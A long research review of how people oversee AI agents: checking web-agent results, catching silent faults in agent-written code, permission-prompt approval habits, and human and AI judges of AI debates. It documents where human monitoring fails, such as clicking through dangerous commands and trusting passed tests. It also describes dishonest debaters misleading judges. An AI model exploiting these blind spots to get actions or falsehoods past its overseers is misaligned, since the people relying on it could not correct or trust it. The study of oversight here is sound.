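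Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed mistakes elsewhere. One task asked which of Apple's directors had not held top executive posts at their companies when they joined the board. The agent named only one of the three. A user could confirm everything the agent had found about that person without discovering that two names were missing. One participant said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

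### What 12 participants can establish

Twelve users are often enough to discover a problem. If a fault in the display would mislead one user in four, there is a 97% chance that it will mislead at least one of 12 randomly chosen users (1 − 0.75¹²). The first study showed that a user can believe a log that doesn't match the browser, and the researchers could see how this happened. But one case is little evidence of how common the problem is.

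Measuring the effect of a new display is harder. When 12 people each try two displays, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, measured on the differences within each person, and can easily miss smaller effects. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52, a medium-sized fall, to 0.94, a large improvement, so the study found no clear change in accuracy but did not rule one out.

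The time saving is also uncertain because its interval includes zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors barely excludes zero, and the researchers examined several other differences, so one could have appeared by chance. Both comparisons also depend on which errors people caught or missed. If the two displays led people to miss different errors, the difference in confidence could partly reflect the errors rather than the display.

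Some features of the study may have made people's checking look better than it usually is. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which several said they wouldn't bother to do in daily life. The researchers suggest this may have narrowed the gap between the displays. Half of the results were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5. If newer models make such mistakes less often, the rarity effect could lead users to miss a larger share of them.

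### A similar pattern with another system

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found much the same pattern with a different design. The researchers first examined 96 runs by web agents and judged that only about a quarter of the steps were needed to check the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their system uses a language model to pick out the important pages and reopens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. In one example, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had set the right filters but searched in Highland Park, a separate city. With HANSEL, a user can see the location on the page and correct it there.

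Fourteen people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and submitted a corrected answer if necessary. They used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary display with source links for the other four. The agent's step-by-step trace was available in both.

| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when the submitted answer was right | 168 s | 130 s |
| Right answers submitted | 75.0% | 82.1% |
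| Right answers submitted when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The differences in time and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. The time result strengthens the evidence that a better-organised trace saves time. It is less clear whether the extra confidence was misplaced, because Zhang and colleagues did not report confidence separately for right and wrong answers. They noticed that some users checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, without carefully examining whether those actions were correct, which is the same mistake of treating a plausible process as proof.

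Screen recordings suggest that HANSEL saved time because people using the ordinary display often repeated the agent's search in their own browser. Among cases where people submitted a right answer, they did all their checking inside the interface in only 2 of 42 with the ordinary display, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL. An independent search takes longer, but it can find something the agent never saw. HANSEL shows only pages the agent visited, and in tests it left out about 14% of those that human annotators considered necessary.

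### Overseeing an agent while it works

All of these displays help people check an agent's work after it has finished, which is too late if the agent has already sent an email or paid for the wrong ticket. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and how closely they involved the user.

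Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but users did not become correspondingly better at correcting the ones they could see. No strategy scored best on all of the users' ratings.

Preventing problems can still help a great deal, even if users get no better at catching them. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 30 of 100 tasks and users stop 40% of those actions, so 18 go through. If agreeing on a plan first halves the number of harmful actions to 15, and users still stop 40%, only 9 go through. For instance, a user who specifies the official website in the plan may never have to notice that the agent is taking prices from somewhere else.

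A plan can't prevent every problem, because some choices only arise once the agent is on the page, as with the aquarium's resident prices. Chen and colleagues found that users had to recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement, as well as have the means to intervene. More frequent requests for approval might not help them do this. In Magentic-UI's first study, half the participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a cart, though several wanted to approve payments. If most requests are about harmless actions, users may get into the habit of approving them without looking.

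## Programmers checking code written by an agent

A programmer who doubts an agent's code can run it. The result is stronger evidence than a sensible-looking plan, which misled some users of web agents. But running code reveals a fault only if the programmer tries a case that the code gets wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how people check an agent's code and where their checks fail.

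In the first part of the study, 12 regular users of generative AI described times when they had accepted its output without checking it closely. They said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, and once the AI had been right a few times. Some did this deliberately, and one called it a lack of discipline rather than of awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't checked closely. One person started verifying things again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. With coding agents, people often looked only at whether the result worked. One described asking for a feature, trying a few functions and carrying on without reading the code.

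People can't report a lapse they never noticed, so Dissanayake and colleagues also ran an experiment with planted errors. All 36 participants could program in Python, most at an intermediate level. The researchers logged their prompts, edits and test runs, and recorded their gaze and heart activity. After each task, participants rated how confident they were in the code and how thoroughly they had checked it.

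### Silent and visible faults

Each participant worked with a coding agent on six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct for one task, visibly faulty for another and silently faulty for the third. Before handing over any code, participants had to get it through automated checks. Code with a visible fault failed these checks, and a comment explained the problem, while code with a silent fault passed. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, so code could pass without meeting every requirement. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

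In the billing task, the agent wrote a function to calculate what each member owed, based on approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The table uses invented amounts to show which tests could expose this silent fault.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
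| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Testing the cancelled charge is reasonable because the requirements mention cancellations, but the faulty code handles it correctly. Only the refund makes the faulty code's answer differ from that of correct code, and the programmer still has to realise that $50 is wrong. Reading the code closely could expose the fault, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for might not.

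Nine of the 12 people who had the refund fault fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed the fault in the task of merging overlapping class times. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, so to find the fault a programmer had to test a class that ended exactly when the next one began. The refund fault was probably easier to find because the requirements mentioned refunds, while nothing as obvious pointed to back-to-back classes. In the other four tasks, between 25% and 50% of participants fixed the silent fault. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose to plant.

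### From an extra check to a fix

Participants received silently faulty code 71 times and fixed it in 28 of those cases. Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs, the messages to the agent and the participants' own test code to work out how far each attempt got.

| Stage | Attempts | Why others did not get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent fault | 71 | |
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 | 6 relied on the required checks |
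| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 23 checked only in general ways; 2 fixed the fault by another route |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 | 5 examined a different risk |
| Recognised the fault | 30 | 5 didn't see what the evidence meant |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 didn't manage to repair it |

Participants made 28 fixes in total, including the two made another way. In at least one of those two, the participant found the fault by reading the code.

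Participants did something extra in over 90% of attempts, but in 29 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts they never examined a risk specific to the task. One participant ran the required checks and some test cases, saw them pass and assumed the code was correct. Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, which left the agent to decide what might go wrong. A third, by contrast, asked what the supplied example had left out. The example didn't test whether the code treated uppercase and lowercase letters alike, and when the participant tested this, the code failed.

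To find the fault, a programmer mainly needs to think of testing a refund, but must also recognise the fault in the output. In five attempts, the participant ran the right test and its output showed the fault, but they didn't recognise it. A prompt to test more would not help in these cases.

Classifying a check as general or relevant takes some judgement. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the messages and test code, and the two agreed 75% of the time. Fixing a fault is also a stricter standard than catching it. The catch rate was 45% (32 of 71) counting everyone who recognised the fault, including the two who fixed it by another route. The researchers don't report how often participants wrongly rejected correct code, so sensitivity can't be calculated from the catch rate.

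Better programmers fixed more faults. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Confidence, time and eye movements

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether a fault remained. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts (79%). In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent fault and 4.12 when they hadn't. They then saw how their first three solutions had done, but the averages in the second round were 4.22 and 3.94, so the feedback did little to make their confidence more accurate.

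Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the fault and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people fixed only one of their two silent faults, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on that one. But participants gave these ratings after finishing, so finding a fault may have made them feel more thorough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show how many more faults they would have caught by checking for longer. The billing task had the highest success rate even though participants spent the least time on it, an average of 6.1 minutes.

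People who fixed a fault also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62%, compared with 43%). They may have been reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. An employer who measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore be misled.

In the pooled eye-tracking data, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed a fault than when they missed one (147, compared with 167). Among the 16 people who fixed one fault and missed another, the difference was reversed. Differences between people probably produced the pooled result, for example if better programmers generally move their eyes less. These measures describe how the eyes moved but not which lines people looked at, so they can't show whether people who missed a fault had looked at the faulty line.

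Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not distinguish fixed faults from missed ones, or faulty code from correct code. Signs of arousal mostly declined during the session as people settled in. The pulse sensor in the eye-tracking glasses was too noisy to use. Averages over a whole task could also hide a brief reaction to something suspicious.

### After a visible failure

Several interviewees had said that an obvious mistake made them pay attention again. To see how long this effect lasts, Dissanayake and colleagues looked at silent faults that came after a visible failure in the same round. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after an intervening task with correct code.

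This fits the idea that a single success is enough to restore people's trust, but the second group had only six people, who each had the sequence once or twice. Two or three weak programmers among them could alone have produced a low figure. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046) in the test that treated each person as one unit. It held up when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

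A visible failure also had no detectable effect overall. The paper reports that participants fixed 39% of silent faults that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it, although the second figure is 37% according to its detailed counts. This comparison is weak too, because each person went through the same order twice. By the second round, even people whose silent fault came first had already seen a visible failure.

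The clearest improvement came between rounds, with participants fixing 28% of silent faults in the first (10 of 36) and 51% in the second (18 of 35). They recognised more of the faults in the second round and their checks tended to be better targeted, but they were no more likely to do extra checking. Practice may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that they had just learned some of their solutions were wrong. One participant had felt good about all three solutions, found out one had failed, and suspected "a trap in the questions". Developers at work may not find out about a silent fault for months, if at all.

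### What developers oversee, and when

Short laboratory tasks leave out much of what developers do to keep an agent under control. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they worked with coding agents. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft.

The developers began overseeing the agent before it started work. Some listed things the agent must never delete, or maintained a file of standing instructions about the project, while others kept the default settings. Developers also drafted plans with the agent and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One wrote the crucial lines of code when the agent's plan kept missing the point. Developers put effort into planning partly so that they would have less to review and repair later.

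The programmers rarely watched the agent while it worked, and they only skimmed its log or reasoning when they looked at it. Some took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that giving agents small tasks made close monitoring seem unnecessary. Intervening also had limited value. One developer found that an agent didn't get back on track after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

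Developers talked about reviewing finished code more than any other kind of oversight, and they adjusted their reviews to the project. One developer read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent work freely on a prototype for a demonstration. Developers found it hard to review code they hadn't written, and there was a lot of it. Asking for one correction could also mean reviewing everything again, in case the agent had changed something else.

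To cope with this work, they used four shortcuts.

| Shortcut | When it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Judging the agent's work by its plan | The agent departs from the plan or carries it out badly |
| Treating passed tests as a guarantee | No test covers the faulty case |
| Skimming the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes | The fault is in a detail, or the summary is inaccurate |
| Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area | The developer doesn't know what a mistake would look like |

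One developer shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers matched. Matching answers are only weak reassurance if the two agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because no one can examine everything an agent produces. The interviews are good evidence of which shortcuts these developers used and why, but they can't show how many faults the developers missed by using them. The developers were also experienced, worked at well-resourced companies, and mostly did small tasks, whereas agents now often take on much longer ones.

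### How much a passed test proves

All of the silent faults in Dissanayake's experiment passed the required checks, so a programmer who treated a pass as a guarantee would have missed every one. In ordinary work, a pass is real but limited evidence. Let p be the share of an agent's changes that are faulty, and s the share of faulty changes that fail the tests. If sound changes always pass, the share of passing changes that are still faulty is

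p(1 − s)/(1 − ps)

Suppose 20 of 100 changes are faulty and the other 80 pass the tests. If the tests catch 15 of the faulty changes, then 85 changes pass, and 5 of those (about 6%) are faulty. If the tests catch only 5, then 95 changes pass, and 15 of those (about 16%) are faulty. In both cases, the developer sees the same message that the tests passed.

Many agents run the tests themselves and revise their code until it passes. Developers then see few failures, and the faults that reach them are mostly ones the tests can't detect. Passing can also be weaker evidence that the code is correct if the agent wrote the tests, since an agent that left refunds out of the code may also omit them from the tests.

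Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed knew that their checking depended entirely on the tests. One argued that if people took full responsibility for reviewing test cases, nobody would need to read the code. This would save a lot of work, but people would need to be able to tell good tests from bad ones.

### Judging the tests instead of the code

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers judge assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true and raises an error if it isn't. The assertions in the study were about a function's result. These are much shorter than most programs, so some researchers have proposed that people review them instead of the code.

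In the main experiment, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, each judged ten assertions. They saw a function, a description of what it should do, and an assertion about its result. They had to decide whether the assertion was correct, assuming the function was correct.

One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The wrong assertion keeps repeats from the first list, so it checks for [1, 1] and raises an error when the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion works when the first list has no repeats. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the wrong assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

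Across all the functions, programmers accepted 74% of correct assertions but recognised only 49% of wrong ones. Their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI produces, or that a fault may be harder to establish than correctness. Signal detection theory helps to separate these explanations. If all the judgements came from one reviewer, the catch rate (H) would be 0.49 and the false-alarm rate (F) 0.26, giving a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a threshold (c) of about 0.3. The programmers are somewhat reluctant to reject assertions, but the main problem is that right and wrong assertions look much alike to them. Someone with the same sensitivity and no such reluctance would catch 62% of the wrong assertions but also reject 38% of the correct ones, so telling programmers to be more suspicious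 would mostly replace missed errors with false alarms.

The timing results help to interpret Dissanayake's. Programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they recognised a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. They did not have to repair anything, so the extra 26 seconds must have gone into judging the assertion. They took about as long to accept a correct assertion as to reject one.

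Some assertions came with a comment in ordinary language, but even accurate comments did not detectably improve people's judgement. Vague comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, made people less accurate than exact ones did. Vague comments also raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. A vague comment may make readers feel they have understood the code, so they don't notice what the comment leaves out.

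The researchers asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. Many compared the assertion with the function one condition at a time. This works well when the assertion leaves out a requirement, such as that all inputs must be whole numbers, but less well when every condition seems present and one of them behaves wrongly in an unusual case, such as repeated elements.

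A better way to find such a fault is to look for a counterexample, an input that the function handles correctly but that makes the assertion raise an error. People used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion they already had. Someone who sees nothing suspicious is therefore less likely to look for one. The participant in Dissanayake's study who tested capital letters was prompted by a gap in the evidence, not by anything that looked wrong.

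When people relied at least partly on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases, compared with 4 of the other 38. They may have relied on intuition when an assertion was hard, so this doesn't show that intuition caused the mistakes. The researchers also chose unusually revealing functions, so the percentages are a poor guide to programming in general.

More experienced programmers did no better, unlike in Dissanayake's experiment. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may make different mistakes.

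### The effort of checking

Careful checking is tiring, which may be one reason people skip it. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased the workload of people trying to understand code, regardless of their experience or the code's length. They still had to follow the code, and also had to compare the AI's output with their own understanding of the code.

Fan, Liu and colleagues studied how this effort builds up over several tasks. According to CHI 2026 map's review of *When Help Hurts*, they had 60 people do three Python tasks, with several kinds of AI assistant and with none. The assistants reduced workload and improved the results, so the two studies differ on whether AI makes the work easier. People who only have to understand code have less to gain from an assistant than people who write it, because they have no typing to save. But Fan and colleagues also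 measured the burden of checking, using signs such as failed runs, pauses and switches between activities, and found that it partly accounted for a rise in stress and fatigue from task to task. Fatigue could also have caused some of these signs, since tired people probably pause more and make more mistakes.

Some developers check everything because they will get the blame for mistakes, even though their time and energy are limited. One developer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said that AI had not eased their mental load, because they felt they had to do more and still went through the results line by line.

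### Approvals and interruptions

Companies that make coding agents can observe far more people than an interviewer can, but they seldom know why someone clicked a button. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to a model that classified the transcripts, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. On average, each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that much prose at a normal speed takes ten minutes, so many users probably have to choose what to check.

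Users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows each prompt) compared with 5% for beginners.

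Anthropic's explanation is that beginners have little need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but many interruptions aren't made to catch mistakes. In a sample that Claude classified, 32% of interruptions gave the agent missing technical information or corrected it, and 17% came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt in each turn.

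People approve 97% of the permission prompts an agent shows before it runs a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes a competing agent, also say that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most commands are safe and a careful user should approve them. If q is the share of commands that are dangerous, and H and F are again the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, then

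approval rate = (1 − q)(1 − F) + q(1 − H)

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and two users each reject 3% of the safe ones. One user also rejects every dangerous command, and the other approves them all. The first approves 96.9% of all commands and the second approves 97.0%, so you could hardly tell them apart by their approval rates alone.

The 97% approval rate also excludes commands that ran without a prompt. About half of Claude Code's command-line users have written rules that allow certain commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but plans also leave more room for disagreement, and a rejection may just be a request for changes.

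To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

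This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. The decline over the session fits the idea that approving becomes a habit, though people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth one. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, but the company was arguing that the check should be the new default. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A full comparison would also show how often people and the automated check stop safe commands.

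The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. Developers might look harder at a command that could destroy their own work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but the experiment doesn't show how well they would do it.

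## Judges of debates between AI systems

Debate is a method for overseeing AI on questions where the models know more than the person judging them, such as whether a long contract allows early repayment. The judge can't test an answer about a contract by running it, as a programmer can with code. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, usually over several rounds, and a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. Developers would train the models to win, so that they learn to avoid claims an opponent can refute.

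The judge doesn't have to work out the answer alone. If one model wrongly says that a 200-page contract allows early repayment, the other can quote the clause that forbids it, and the judge needs to read only that clause.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, state the method's underlying assumption that debate rewards honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. This is partly an assumption about people, because even if the honest debater finds a refutation, the judge has to recognise that it succeeds. This is why Irving and Askell wanted researchers to study judges.

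Experiments at OpenAI around 2020, mostly on counterintuitive physics questions, revealed a possible weakness of debate. A dishonest debater could build a long argument whose conclusion both debaters knew was wrong, but the honest debater couldn't say with confidence which step contained the mistake. To a judge, such an argument can look much like a long but sound one. Michael and colleagues did not find this a significant problem in their debates, but those were about short stories, where a single quotation can often settle the matter.

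### Judgements before and after a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., October 2026) reports how debates changed people's existing beliefs. The researchers recruited native English speakers through Prolific and kept 507 responses from five experiments. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each topic had ten questions, and each question had one true and one false statement. The researchers took the true statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check them.

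Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that people have or have not built aircraft that fly faster than sound. They then chose between two narrower statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, restricting an existing market, or that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. They also rated their confidence in the narrower choice from 0 to 100. Participants had to choose even if they had never thought about the subject, so some of these beliefs were probably guesses, much like the preferences that chatbot raters construct on the spot.

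Next, the judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. They answered an attention-check question, then chose a statement and rated their confidence again. For comparison, another group went through consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong and the judge can question the model.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average confidence |
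|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 | 18 | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 | 41.3% | 57.61% | 19 | 4 | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 | 50.56% | 58.43% | – | – | 53 → 57 |

The improvement from 41.3% to 57.61% was statistically significant (p = .028, after correcting for the number of tests). The test compares the 19 people who switched to the right answer with the 4 who switched away from it, and leaves out everyone who kept their answer.

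Because the group started below 50%, some improvement could have come from people switching at random. If a quarter of them had switched regardless of their first answer, 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 or 10 to the wrong one. But 35% of those who started with the wrong answer changed it, compared with 11% of those who started with the right one, so the debates must have helped people tell the statements apart.

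The debates did not make people good judges, however. Fifty-three of the 92 ended with the right answer, which is not clearly better than chance (the 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 67%). Among people who had started with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement after reading the case against it.

With consultancy, people changed their minds more often than with debate (34 of 80, compared with 23 of 92), but about equally in both directions, as would happen if many of them followed the consultant whichever side it argued. The debate group improved by about 19 percentage points more (interval roughly 2 to 36), although it also had more room to improve.

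### Did the correction carry over to related questions?

In another experiment, Carro and colleagues had participants read a debate about one question and then answer a different one on the same topic, to find out whether people had corrected their wider belief or only learned the answer to one question. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They write in their introduction that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their results don't establish this.

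The figures of 50.56% and 58.43% come from different questions, and the second set may have been easier. A group that answered the related questions without first reading a relevant debate would have shown how hard they were, but there was no such group. The researchers therefore tested whether 58.43% was better than chance, and found that it was not reliably better (interval 49% to 67%). The reported p = 1.0 is corrected for multiple tests. Without the correction it would be about 0.14, which leaves open whether there was any transfer.

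Carro and colleagues also point out that people ended up about equally accurate on the debated question and the related one. But the interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so a large loss can't be ruled out. A better test would ask the related question both before and after the debate, and have half the participants read a debate on an unrelated topic.

### What confidence predicted

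Judges were right more often when they were more confident. When Carro and colleagues pooled two of the experiments, 61.3% of all judgements after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the cutoff to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the judgements. A developer could use a cutoff to discard doubtful verdicts, but about a quarter of the remaining ones would still be wrong.

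A rise in confidence is a much poorer guide. Confidence rose most after consultancy, which did not improve accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, consultancy raised confidence by 20.0% and debate by 9.9%. Debate also led to more accurate judgements than consultancy, both for judges with mainstream views and, to a lesser extent, for those sceptical of the scientific consensus.

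Discussion between judges had a similar effect to consultancy. In one of Carro's experiments, small groups talked after reading a debate, and their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining independent verdicts worked better. The researchers formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. This is close to what the majority formula gives for judges who are each right slightly less than 60% of the time.

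### AI judges

The same study tested AI models as judges, and the results varied widely. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could have been due to chance (p = .068). Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were far more accurate than people both before and after the debates, although the paper's title could give the opposite impression. People improved more, probably because the models already knew many of the facts and had less to learn. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

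The researchers created AI judges that were wrong at the start by instructing models to hold a false general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to compare with the human ones because a model that kept the false belief may have been following its instructions even if the debate was persuasive.

Debate may also be a poor format for weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let models change their answers and work together to find the crux of their disagreement. With weaker AI models as judges, accuracy on expert-level questions was 62.1%, compared with 49.2% for debate. But their method assumes that the models are honestly looking for the answer, while debate is supposed to work even when one of them is not.

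### When the judge knows the model's answer

In most debate experiments, the judge doesn't know which answer the model would give if asked directly. In practice, the judge might know or guess it, and might trust the model because it is usually right. *Confirmation bias* tested how this affects people, mostly without debate. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs.

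In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They knew GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

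The research questions did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them and 75% for GPT-4 alone. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several wrote that they had found nothing that contradicted the AI, which is weak evidence if their search was unlikely to turn up a contradiction. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

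The researchers tested debate only in a smaller preliminary experiment, in which 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 about each question. Those who also saw one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. The model alone scored 75%. Neither debater could reply to the other, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates. It does show that an assigned consultant, who is wrong half the time, is easier to beat than a good model that chooses its own answer. The researchers knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges who simply consulted a frontier model in this way.

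People can outperform a model without evaluating its arguments. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and someone who knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions copies the model on the other 80. They would get about 80 right, five more than the model, but they would catch none of its mistakes on the questions they couldn't answer themselves. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people chatting with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, the people who chatted with the model were right more often after shorter conversations, which fits this strategy better than careful cross-examination.

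### What judges' mistakes revealed

Two earlier experiments provide more detail about how judges went wrong. Both used questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which software checked against the text. The judges started with little reason to prefer either answer.

Michael and colleagues had 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, act as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. This difference was still statistically significant, though barely, after adjusting for differences between judges. The conditions were not perfectly matched, because the team started collecting consultancies months after debates.

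In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 Turbo. Their 21 judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The researchers had trained the judges and dismissed those who agreed too little with the others or explained their decisions poorly.

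Letting judges question the debaters did not affect accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment. This is surprising because questions had apparently helped the judges in one of Irving and Askell's informal trials. A question helps only if the judge knows what to ask and the debater answers it well, and Khan and colleagues found a few cases where the honest debater ignored the question.

Both teams read the debates that had ended in a wrong verdict and noted one or more factors that had contributed to each error. Khan and colleagues also used the judges' written explanations.

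| Cause of a wrong verdict in a debate | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater made poor use of the evidence | 46% | 67% |
| The judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| The judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| The honest debater didn't answer the opponent properly | 21% | 26% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | The number of rounds was fixed |

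Stronger debaters should choose better quotations, but they may not help a judge who overlooks a quotation or ends the debate before hearing a reply. The figures are rough because Michael's percentages are based on only about 24 debates, and because an argument can look clearer to researchers who know the right answer than it did to the judge.

The written explanations were most useful where they conflicted with the verdict. In 4% of wrong verdicts in Khan's debates, the explanation showed that the judge had selected the wrong answer by accident. In an accuracy score, these accidents look the same as verdicts where the judge was fooled.

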